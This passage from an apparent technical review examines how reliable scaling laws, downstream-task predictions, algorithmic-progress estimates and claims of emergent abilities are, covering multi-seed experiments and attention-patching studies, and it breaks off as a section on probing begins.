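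The extra exponent changes the fitted constants but not the equation for the best model size, since whatever minimises the bracket also minimises its $k$th power. Videau and colleagues report that the gap between the two formulas' recommended numbers of tokens per parameter grows to 100-fold at the compute of the largest present-day models, and that their own formula follows the measured ratios more closely. If the formulas agreed at some level of compute, a 100-fold gap after 100,000 times more compute would require exponents for model size that differ by 0.2. That is much more than the difference between the neural network's exponent and the formula's on the Chinchilla data. One likely reason is that the newer collections include more lopsided combinations, such as small models trained on huge amounts of text. The standard formula is least accurate for these runs, and they can distort its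 constants.

Even the ranking of formulas can depend on who fits them. The Farseer project, described in *Predictable Scale* (2025), proposed a formula in which the exponent for data varies with model size, and found that it fitted much better than the standard one. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) reproduces the Farseer formula's strong results at predicting much larger runs. But when Videau and colleagues fitted the formula to Farseer's own runs, its error within the fitted range was 1.73 percent, more than twice that of the standard formula. They used the same fitting procedure for every formula, which is fair in one sense but may not suit a formula with nine constants. The Farseer formula's error also varied more from one subset of the data to the next, which would be expected if the search often stopped before finding the best constants.

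Two formulas can also fit almost equally well but imply different limits on how low the loss can go. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the standard formula and Farseer's to 117 models trained on computer code. The average error was 1.03 percent for the standard formula and 0.82 percent for Farseer's. The standard formula implies that the loss can never fall below about 0.22, while Farseer's implies that it can approach zero. A difference of 0.2 percentage points in error is too small to support conclusions about the limits of scaling.

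### How much tuning a small model needs

All these fits assume that each loss is the lowest that a model of that size can reach with that much data. If the hyperparameters are poor, the loss is too high, and no choice of formula can correct it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the main reason researchers have found scaling laws unreliable in small models.

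They trained models with about 4 million to 268 million parameters, drawing seven hyperparameters for each model at random from very wide ranges. The learning rate, for example, could be anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.1. They fitted laws to the best results from the four smallest sizes, up to 34 million parameters, and tested the predictions on larger models. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the points were still too noisy for a reliable estimate. A law appeared with 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

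The number 256 depends on how wide the search is. A team that started from well-chosen published settings would waste fewer runs than one that drew learning rates from a range spanning four orders of magnitude. But the experiment shows how a real regularity can disappear when each point is the best of only a few attempts.

Lourie and colleagues also compared six ways of counting parameters, which differ in whether they include the embedding table, the last layer and the computation done by attention. All six gave a reasonable scaling law. The test was demanding because, by their formula, the last layer makes up about 93 percent of the count for the smallest model and 19 percent for the largest.

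This seems to conflict with Pearce and Song and with Porian and colleagues, who traced most of the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents to parameter counting. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* supports the parameter-counting explanation. In networks with only two layers, it finds an exponent of 0.74 for model size when the parameter count excludes embeddings, and nearly equal growth of model size and data when the count includes them.

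The findings are compatible because they concern the stability of different things. Lourie and colleagues asked whether a law fits and predicts the loss of larger models, while the earlier studies asked how it divides compute between model size and data. Counting parameters differently may change the split a law implies while leaving its loss predictions about as accurate. So parameter counting remains relevant to the Chinchilla dispute even with thorough tuning, but miscounting is probably not why laws fail to appear in small models. The same distinction explains why learning-rate decay had little effect on the exponent in the earlier studies but reduced the squared error of Lourie and colleagues' predictions by 98 percent.

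### Why larger models are easier to tune

Lourie and colleagues measured how often a random configuration came close to the best one. They expressed loss in bits per character, which allows comparisons between different ways of splitting text into tokens. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of configurations came within 0.1 bits of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. If the draws are independent, four attempts on the larger model have a 73 percent chance of finding at least one such configuration, and the smaller model needs 16 attempts for the same chance. Coming within 0.1 bits still isn't close enough for a good law, since the best law's typical error at 268 million parameters was only about 0.004 bits.

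Their explanation uses the shape of the loss near the best settings. Moving away from those settings raises the loss roughly in proportion to the square of the distance, but only in some directions. A change in one hyperparameter can offset a change in another, and some hardly matter. Let $\gamma$ be the number of directions that do matter. Leaving aside random noise, the gap between the best of $M$ random attempts and the best possible loss shrinks in proportion to

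$$M^{-2/\gamma}$$

Halving the gap takes four times as many attempts if $\gamma$ is 4, but only about 1.4 times as many if $\gamma$ is 1. In the experiments, $\gamma$ fell to about 1 as the models grew. Training on more data had much less effect on $\gamma$, although it also helped bring more configurations close to the best.

Lourie and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to settings should eventually fall because, with any decent settings, the loss should approach the same floor as parameters and data increase without limit. If poor settings add, say, 10 percent to the part of the loss above the floor, the penalty shrinks as that part shrinks. But none of the models they built to predict how the best settings and their importance change with scale was fully successful.

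Tuning some model sizes better than others can also change the slope of a scaling law. If a team puts the same modest effort into tuning every size, its small models will end up further from their best loss than its large ones. Loss will then seem to fall faster with size than it would if every model were well tuned.

Thorough tuning doesn't make distant predictions reliable either. Scaling laws that Lourie and colleagues fitted to independent sets of runs agreed near the data but gave very different values for the loss at unlimited scale. This affected their comparison of two language model designs, one that rescales activations before each layer's main calculation and one that rescales them after. Rescaling before gave lower loss over the sizes tested. When the loss at unlimited scale was estimated separately for each design, the fitted curves crossed beyond those sizes and rescaling after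 appeared better, but the curves didn't cross when both designs shared a single value. Lourie and colleagues favour rescaling before, mainly because it gave lower loss where they had data and was easier to tune.

Their method is practical because a compute-optimal run of a model with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million parameters. But they recommend it only for comparing models trained on the same data. The laboratory choosing between recipes A and B is changing the data, so a lower loss may not mean a more capable model.

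### From loss to downstream tasks

In some studies, accuracy on a downstream task has followed the loss closely enough for a simple formula:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx b + a\,e^{cL}$$

Here $L$ is the loss on some validation text, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted for each task. The points should lie on a straight line once the loss is transformed. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues and found this straight line in only 18 of them, or 39 percent.

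They sorted the plots into six categories: predictable tasks, tasks on which better models did worse, tasks where performance changed direction, noisy tasks, tasks with no clear trend, and tasks with a sudden improvement that follows an S-shaped curve. The 61 percent of tasks outside the predictable category therefore include some on which larger models did improve. They sorted by the shape of the plots rather than by a stated numerical cut-off, so another team might well count a few tasks differently. The 46 tasks are also not a random sample of everything people want models to do. The figure is best taken as evidence that irregular trends are common in widely used tests.

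The choice of validation text can reverse a comparison between training datasets. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, the two sets of models performed equally well at the same loss when loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better at the same loss. On CoQA, which tests answers to questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models were ahead with one validation set and the C4 models with the other.

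These comparisons use the same networks and test scores, and differ only in the text used to measure the loss on the horizontal axis. C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it probably has to be larger or train for longer to reach a given loss on code, and it will then tend to do better on ordinary English. This helps explain the reversal. It also shows that "better at the same loss" has no clear meaning unless we specify which text the loss was measured on.

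Lourie and colleagues then compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of Magnusson and colleagues, who had used several of the same training collections and tests. The two teams' models differed in architecture, and their tests differed in prompts and sometimes in the number of answer options. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' study but followed a clean trend in Magnusson and colleagues'. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in Gadre and colleagues' study, for the fairly harmless reason that Magnusson and colleagues' models covered too narrow a range of losses for the trend to be visible.

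### Equal loss and continuous scores

One reply is that researchers don't always need to predict a task score. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on the same data with the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, hyperparameters or architecture. Lourie and colleagues relied on this finding in a 2026 study and checked it on several tests. The curve relating loss to accuracy can be irregular, but models with the same loss fall near the same point on it. A design that reaches every loss with less compute should therefore reach every ability with less compute, whether or not anyone can predict when that ability will appear.

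This is a good reason to use loss when comparing two architectures, but it doesn't extend to models with different training data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) used loss on general web text to predict how 18 models from six families would rank on difficult reasoning tests. The rank correlation with actual performance averaged only 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The models also differed in their training after pretraining, which can change task performance substantially without changing pretraining compute (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026).

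Patel and colleagues propose better scores, which measure how well a model predicts each token of an expert's written solution. They use statistics such as how highly the model ranks the expert's next token and how uncertain it is. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give high probability to the important steps once it has seen the earlier ones, so these scores can improve while accuracy is still near zero. A weighted combination of the scores raised the rank correlation to 0.81 on tests left out when choosing the weights, compared with 0.54 for the best single score. When they used the scores from early checkpoints to predict accuracy after up to 18 times more compute, the error was roughly half that of existing methods.

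Accuracy itself can also be predictable under controlled conditions. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 popular benchmarks. For a fixed number of tokens per parameter, they found that accuracy $Q$ follows

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

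where $A$ and $\alpha$ are specific to each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing scores zero. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and a model scores 50 percent. With ten times more compute, the formula predicts about 65 percent, and with another ten times about 76 percent. In the real experiments, the average error was 2 percentage points on runs with up to 6.7 times more compute than the fitted ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 5.6 points.

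These results don't refute the 39 percent figure. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training setup constant and chose 12 well-known benchmarks. They also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. This is a sensible form of prediction screening, but it means the formula applies only after a skill has begun to appear. It helps little with tasks on which every affordable model still scores near chance.

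### Estimating the rate of algorithmic progress

Researchers also use scaling laws to measure how quickly AI methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8 times more efficient each year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where those gains came from.

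The gain $f(C)$ is the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old method trained with compute $C$. In very small models, moving from an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to a modern transformer with all the tested improvements produced a gain of 7.9. Multiplying the gains from the separate improvements would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, the total gain was below 100.

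The gain grew with scale, however. For a stricter loss target, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9 to 29. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as $K_1 C^{-\gamma_1}$ for the old method and $K_2 C^{-\gamma_2}$ for the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{K_1}{K_2}\right)^{1/\gamma_2} C^{\,1-\gamma_1/\gamma_2}$$

The gain from a new method is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, but it keeps growing with compute if the new method has the larger exponent, even if nobody invents anything further. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 levels of compute and get a 3,360-fold total gain. They attribute 88 percent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the move from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's.

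The annual rate of efficiency improvement depends on the reference method. For example, in a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year. The same models are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the annual rate relative to those is zero. A claim that algorithms improve by a certain percentage each year therefore needs to specify the reference method and the amount of compute.

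The size of the gain at 2023 scale is much less certain than this argument. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their laws to models with fewer than 30 million parameters, where tuning matters most, and they acknowledge that a more thorough search might find better settings for LSTMs. If compute, $C$, grows about fourfold a year, as they assume, a 63 percent annual rise in the gain means it grows roughly as $C^{0.35}$. Over a 100,000-fold increase in compute, lowering that exponent by a quarter would divide the estimated gain by about 2.7.

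## Are emergent abilities a product of the metric or the seed?

Formulas that predict task accuracy from compute work only once models score clearly above chance. Claims about emergent abilities concern the stage before that.

### The original claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against training compute, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

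Their examples come from published results on five families of language models. One is a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, until the 13-billion-parameter version did much better. For Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at 68 billion. On MMLU, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion clearly did. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored at chance, but Google's PaLM scored above it at 540 billion parameters.

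Each point on these graphs is a separate model, so a jump between two neighbouring points may be based on just two training runs. The scale at which the jump occurs also depends on the model family. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's better training data and some design differences could explain this, although nobody had tested each difference separately. They accept that the same ability can appear at different scales in different models.

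### The mirage argument

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is $m$ tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Exact match, a metric that gives credit only for a perfect answer, then has an expected score of

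$$p^{m}$$

while the expected number of wrong tokens is $m(1-p)$. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

If these rows are four models of increasing size, exact match makes it look as if the first two can't do the task and the last one can, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues say, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

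Small tests make the jump look sharper. On 100 questions, the first model in the table would most likely get none right, so it would look completely unable to do the task. Gaps between model sizes have a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues could query four GPT-3 models, and there was nothing between the one with 6.7 billion parameters and the one with 175 billion.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps in ability come from the metric, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance improved smoothly with model size when the same answers were scored by the number of edits needed to correct them. With exact match, which counts only fully correct answers, even the smallest model scored above chance once there were many more test questions. The paper also creates a jump deliberately, using networks trained to reconstruct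 small photographs. These networks improved smoothly with size, but counting only the photographs whose error fell below a chosen cutoff made an ability appear to emerge.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument that emergence is a product of the metric. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among models whose task scores were still near chance. They thought the metric was at best an incomplete explanation, because many emergent tasks are classification tasks, which don't require a model to get a long answer entirely right.

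Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too. On a two-option question, raising the probability of the right option from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. These changes produce a jump in the average score only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size. But when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored some of LaMDA's emergent multiple-choice tasks with a continuous measure, the jumps disappeared.

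They also found that exact match and multiple-choice scoring accounted for over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed for BIG-Bench. That figure would mean less if most of the tasks used one of those two metrics anyway. They add that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few sharp jumps would probably appear by chance.

The argument is convincing for arithmetic and other tasks with long exact answers. It undermines the inference from a sudden rise in the score to a sudden change in the model. Exact match can still be the right measure, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a person who needs correct sums may well find that models become useful quite suddenly. Schaeffer's public statements went further than the paper. In an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, he said that the mirage "only exists because of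 the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says that some previously claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Flat stretches that remain under continuous measures

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted task scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of twelve tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two versions of a school mathematics test, all three models scored at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved.

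To see whether this depended on the metric, they rescored the two exams with two continuous measures. One was the probability of the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had also used. For one question it is

$$\sum_j (y_j - \hat{y}_j)^2$$

where $\hat{y}_j$ is the probability the model gives to option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that the early improvement doesn't count.

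On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5 if A is correct a quarter of the time. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, yet a family of models that moved from the first behavior to the second would appear to improve smoothly. Only a score below 0.75 indicates knowledge, and no model achieved that before the threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects the LaMDA results, where by their calculation only the largest model did better than guessing. That calculation assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the scores by the number of options, which Du and colleagues inferred from the values on the graph.

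This is good evidence that a continuous metric doesn't always remove the flat stretch. But Du and colleagues describe the improvement after the threshold as gradual, so their graphs bend rather than jump. The threshold applies only to their data and tokenizer, because losses on different corpora aren't comparable. They redefine an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. This definition keeps the claim that extrapolation fails, but no longer treats size itself as the deciding factor.

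Another reply is that some networks have too few layers to compute the solution to a task. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers for the task's difficulty. Changing the metric wouldn't let a shallower network solve it. It is less clear how often such limits explain the jumps in large models, which usually have dozens of layers.

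### Hundreds of seeds on counting and addition

All of this evidence uses one or a few training runs at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, first released in 2025, asked what happens with hundreds. They trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks:

- In the counting task, the network receives two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. It trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to handle 60 in the test. There were 250 seeds at each network size.
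- In the addition task, the network adds long numbers, writing the digits in reverse order with hints that mark their positions. It trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and had to handle 40 in the test. There were 200 seeds at each size.

They varied model size by adding either layers or attention heads. An attention head determines how much each token draws on each earlier token.

To measure how abrupt a scaling curve is, they used an existing score called breakthroughness. For scores $y_1, y_2, \dots$ from the smallest model to the largest, and assuming that performance improves overall, it is

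$$B = \frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\mathrm{median}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

$B$ is the total gain divided by the size of a typical step. If five models score 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, every step is 0.2 and $B$ is 4. If they score 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.88 and 0.9, the typical step is 0.02 and $B$ is 45. A companion score, linearity, uses the mean of the squared steps instead of the median, so one large step lowers linearity.

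On the counting task, seed 93 gave the most abrupt curve and seed 205 the most linear, although the data and hyperparameters were the same. These are the extremes of 250 curves, so they exaggerate the usual difference. Zhao and colleagues also note that using the same seed at different sizes doesn't meaningfully connect the networks, because they start from unrelated weights. Each curve is therefore a series of independent draws, and a laboratory that trains one network per size gets only one such series.

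The draws vary so much because the results are bimodal. At many sizes, some of the addition networks handled 40-digit numbers well and others mostly failed, with few in between. A curve looks smooth if successive draws come from the same group, and it jumps when a failure is followed by a success.

As the networks grew, the most common score rose suddenly, much like a published emergent ability, while the average score rose more gradually. The share of runs that scored above 20 percent and the average score of those runs also rose more gradually, except between two and three layers, where successful runs suddenly appeared.

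Zhao and colleagues interpret that exception as the minimum capacity for the task. One-layer counting networks of every width failed on the longer sequences, even though they were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. This agrees with the result about retrieval and minimum depth. But on the addition task, some runs succeeded at sizes where most still failed. Someone who trained one network per size would probably overestimate the capacity the task requires.

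On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the networks got wider. Among successful runs, defined here as those above 50 percent accuracy, average accuracy rose throughout. The dip came entirely from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded, which can't be seen from the average alone.

### Two clusters under a continuous measure

Exact match could have created these clusters, since it turns slightly different networks into complete successes and complete failures. To check, Zhao and colleagues took the loss on the worst token in each answer and averaged this over the test:

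$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ \max_i\ \ell_i(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of test sequences and $\ell_i(x)$ is the loss on token $i$ of sequence $x$. The measure is continuous because a small change in the probabilities causes only a small change in the worst loss. The addition networks still formed two clusters. The counting networks did too at some sizes, but their failures were more spread out.

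Zhao and colleagues chose the worst token as their measure because wrong tokens are rare, so averaging over the whole answer would hide the failures. One could object that this measure is harsh, and that Schaeffer and colleagues had warned about nonlinear metrics as well as discontinuous ones. A steep continuous measure can split one broad group of results into two, so this test alone doesn't fully settle the question. Zhao and colleagues' later experiments with ordinary loss are more convincing.

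### How gradual change can look like a jump

An invented example shows how two clusters can produce a jump. Suppose every successful run scores 0.9 and every failed run scores 0, and that larger models succeed more often:

| Chance of success | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.9 |

Suppose each run scores 0.9 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. As the chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the mean score rises from 0.36 to 0.54, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 0.9.

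Suppose several laboratories each train one model at the size with a 0.4 chance of success and one at the size with a 0.6 chance, and all of them measure correctly. The probability of a failure followed by a success is 0.6 × 0.6, so 36 percent of them would see an ability emerge. Another 24 percent would see two failures, 24 percent would see two successes, and 16 percent would find that the larger model lacked a skill the smaller one had.

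A few extra runs wouldn't resolve the disagreement. With ten runs at each size, the difference between the two observed success rates has a standard deviation of about 0.22, which is larger than the true difference of 0.2. With 200 runs at each size, the standard deviation falls to about 0.05, which is why Zhao and colleagues needed hundreds of seeds.

In this example, a perturbation interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile would run from 0 to 0.9 at both of these sizes. It would not show that no runs score in the middle of that range or that the larger models succeed more often. For results like these, the share of runs that succeed and the average score of the successful runs are more informative.

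### Eighty versions of a partly reset language model

Training a modern language model from scratch 80 times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an openly available family of models, and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then continued training all the parameters on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 different sets of random weights for each mixture, or 20 for some experiments on the larger model.

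For the model with 0.5 billion parameters, the result depended on the share of MMLU data. With 5 percent, most runs scored close to zero, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because the models failed to produce a valid choice. With 10 percent, the runs split into one cluster near zero and another at 25 percent or above. With more than 20 percent, all 80 runs scored around or above 25 percent. The model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around or above 25 percent in every run, even with 10 percent.

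The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on MMLU answers instead of accuracy. For the smaller model with 10 percent MMLU data, a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). The loss also showed clusters among poorly performing runs that were not visible in accuracy, the opposite of what one would expect from the mirage argument. The training loss of the 80 runs, however, had a distribution with a single smooth peak. Someone who looked only at training loss, or used it for prediction screening, would have missed the clusters.

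Partial reinitialisation is a clever substitute for full pretraining, but it can't provide even a rough estimate of how often a full pretraining run would fail to acquire the skill. All 80 runs inherited the same lower layers, so they shared almost everything the original model had learned. New pretraining runs would differ in those layers too, which could increase the variation, but they would also train on far more text, which could give slow runs time to catch up.

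The skill is also narrow. The clusters differ mainly in whether the model answers in the multiple-choice format, which the original Qwen2.5 could already do before the reset. The results therefore show a model relearning a format from a concentrated set of examples. They don't establish that knowledge of law or the ability to reason appears at random in a model trained from scratch.

Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on a grammar task, with 80 seeds per setting. The models had to turn statements into questions by moving the right verb to the front. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question begins with "Does", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb would begin with "Doesn't". The question examples in the training data fitted both rules. Most six-layer models applied the correct rule every time, and some applied the wrong rule every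 time, while three-layer models mostly scored around 70 percent. The clusters here correspond to the two rules, and larger models were more likely to apply one rule consistently.

This task also shows that averages do not always change gradually. When the share of helpful sentences in the training data reached 10 percent, the mean over all 80 seeds jumped from near zero to about 80 percent, so the chance of success can change abruptly too.

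### Skills that appear at random times

The partial resets don't show whether ordinary pretraining has the same randomness. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in the fifty PolyPythias runs, which include ten seeds at each model size. Each task was a single prompt with one correct next token. One prompt, for example, was a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number. A model had acquired the skill if it gave the correct token the highest probability, and the researchers searched the saved checkpoints for the first one where this happened.

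Some seeds never learned to copy the string at the smaller sizes, but all ten did at 160 and 410 million parameters. The step at which the skill appeared varied widely between seeds of the same size, but it came earlier on average in larger models. Broadly the same trends held for three other skills: completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The last skill was often missing from most runs, even in models about the size of the smallest GPT-2.

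Whether the correct token ranks first is all-or-nothing, so they also tracked the token's probability. It stayed very low, then rose sharply between consecutive checkpoints. But after the first few hundred steps, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about two billion tokens, so a rise that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous. The result shows that the change is fast compared with the whole of training, but not that it happens all at once.

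### The attention-patching test

Baherwani and colleagues think a skill appears when the network learns where to look. To copy a string, for instance, one attention head can find the previous token while another finds the place where the same token occurred earlier. They tested this by moving attention patterns from one checkpoint to another:

1. Take the first checkpoint that has the skill and the last one before it.
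2. Run the prompt through the later network and record each head's attention pattern, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others.
3. Run the same prompt through the earlier network, but force one head to use the recorded pattern. All the other weights stay as they were.
4. Repeat this for every head, and rank the heads by how much the swap raises the probability of the correct token.
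5. Force up to 16 of the top heads to use their recorded patterns at the same time.

The last step recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and swapping more heads had a larger effect. The researchers left out heads whose only change was to attend more to the first token, a common pattern with no obvious connection to the task.

This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing. It suggests that the earlier network mainly lacked the right pattern and already had most of what it needed to use it. But the researchers chose heads that raised the probability, so some increase was guaranteed. The test also covers only one prompt at a time. Different examples of the copying task became solvable at different steps, and in the 410-million-parameter models the sets of important heads for two examples overlapped by only 23 percent on average. That is nearly five times the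 overlap of random sets, but too low to suggest that a single mechanism switches on once for the whole skill.

To find out what makes a pattern hard to learn, the researchers trained transformers on artificial tasks where they knew the right pattern. In one, each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network found the right inputs for another output bit. Networks trained from different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the correct inputs, the loss fell smoothly and almost immediately.

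A second task required attention only to neighbouring cells in the previous row of a grid. Longer rows made the flat period longer, and with 512 cells no network made progress in 10,000 steps unless the researchers again pushed attention towards the right cells. More attention heads also helped in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head learns separately, so when a network has more heads, at least one is more likely to learn a useful pattern early. This would explain why larger models acquire skills sooner and more reliably, although the researchers haven't tested that explanation directly in language models. They studied only elementary skills in models with under a billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the explanation extends to larger models or more complex skills.

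### How smooth averages can hide random skills

Average accuracy was largely consistent from seed to seed in these same fifty training runs. As with answers to single questions, an average over many skills can be stable even if each skill depends on chance.

Suppose a test covers 400 skills, and a training run at one model size has a 0.4 chance of learning each of them, independently. It will learn 160 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the chance is 0.6 at a larger size, the larger model will learn 240 on average and almost certainly score higher overall. For any one skill, though, there is still a 16 percent chance that only the smaller model has learned it. Training loss averages over even more skills, so it can fall smoothly even when individual skills are learned suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues see their results as support for this idea, which Michaud and colleagues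 proposed in 2023.

The averaging works only if the skills are fairly independent. When a run fails as a whole, as two of the Pythia runs did, many skills disappear together and the average falls too. Averaging also works less well for narrow tests. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) trained two kinds of small language model with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the loss across seeds was at most 0.03 on almost every collection of text, but on a set of yes-or-no questions it was 0.17 for one kind of model and 0.08 for the other.

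Some skills vary little between seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations, and measured the gap between the best and worst seed on a scale from 0 to 1. The median gap was 0.02, and a tenth of the gaps were above 0.16. When accuracy is well above chance, those gaps correspond to about 1 and 8 percentage points. The scale compresses differences near chance, so some of the agreement may come from phenomena that no seed had learned. Still, the seed seems to matter most for skills that a model of a given size can only just learn, and much less for skills that are far too hard or already easy.

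### Which versions of the claim survive

The modest version of the claim, that larger models have abilities smaller ones lack, still holds in several cases under a different metric. Du and colleagues' models stayed at chance on exams even under continuous measures, and some artificial tasks require a minimum depth. When the seed changes, usually only a weaker claim holds, that larger models are more likely to acquire the ability. The original claim is strictly true only when the smaller models are below the minimum capacity, where every seed fails.

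The claim that an ability arrives suddenly as models grow is weaker. For arithmetic scored by exact match, the sudden jump disappears under a better metric. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the gap between successful and failed runs remains under a better metric, so the jump in a single series of models can be real. But another series with different seeds may jump at a different size or improve smoothly. A sudden change in the success rate across many seeds is much better evidence of a threshold, and one occurred between two and three layers on the addition task.

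Claims that an ability emerges at a particular number of parameters have little support. PaLM had already shown that the number varies between model families, and the experiments with many seeds show that it can change when only the seed changes.

Sudden learning within a training run has held up better. It appears in many seeds, and in the probability of the correct token as well as in accuracy, but its timing is unstable. A researcher can reasonably claim that Pythia models learn to copy strings abruptly, but not that they do so at step 20,000.

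The success rate across training runs may be predictable even when the outcome of a single run isn't. If the rate changes gradually with model size, researchers could estimate it from many small runs and extrapolate, but they would need more than one run per size. Even if they knew the rate was exactly 0.6, they couldn't tell whether the next run would succeed. That matters most to a laboratory that can afford only one large run, and nobody has repeated full pretraining often enough at that scale to know whether the results fall into two clusters. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports one low score that it suggests could be an occasional failure rather than ordinary noise, but three runs are too few to tell.

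## Do probing results survive a change of probe, data or prompt?

The seed of a training run can affect whether a network acquires a borderline skill, but probing results varied little between seeds in the PolyPythias training runs. A probing result can still change if the probe, the labelled examples, the layer or the prompt changes.

### How researchers train a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, went about it as follows:

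1. They collected 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false, and set aside 30 percent for testing.
2. They ran every statement through a trained network without changing its weights, and recorded the activations for the final token at one layer. Each token in these networks can draw only on earlier tokens, so the final one is the only position with access to the whole statement.
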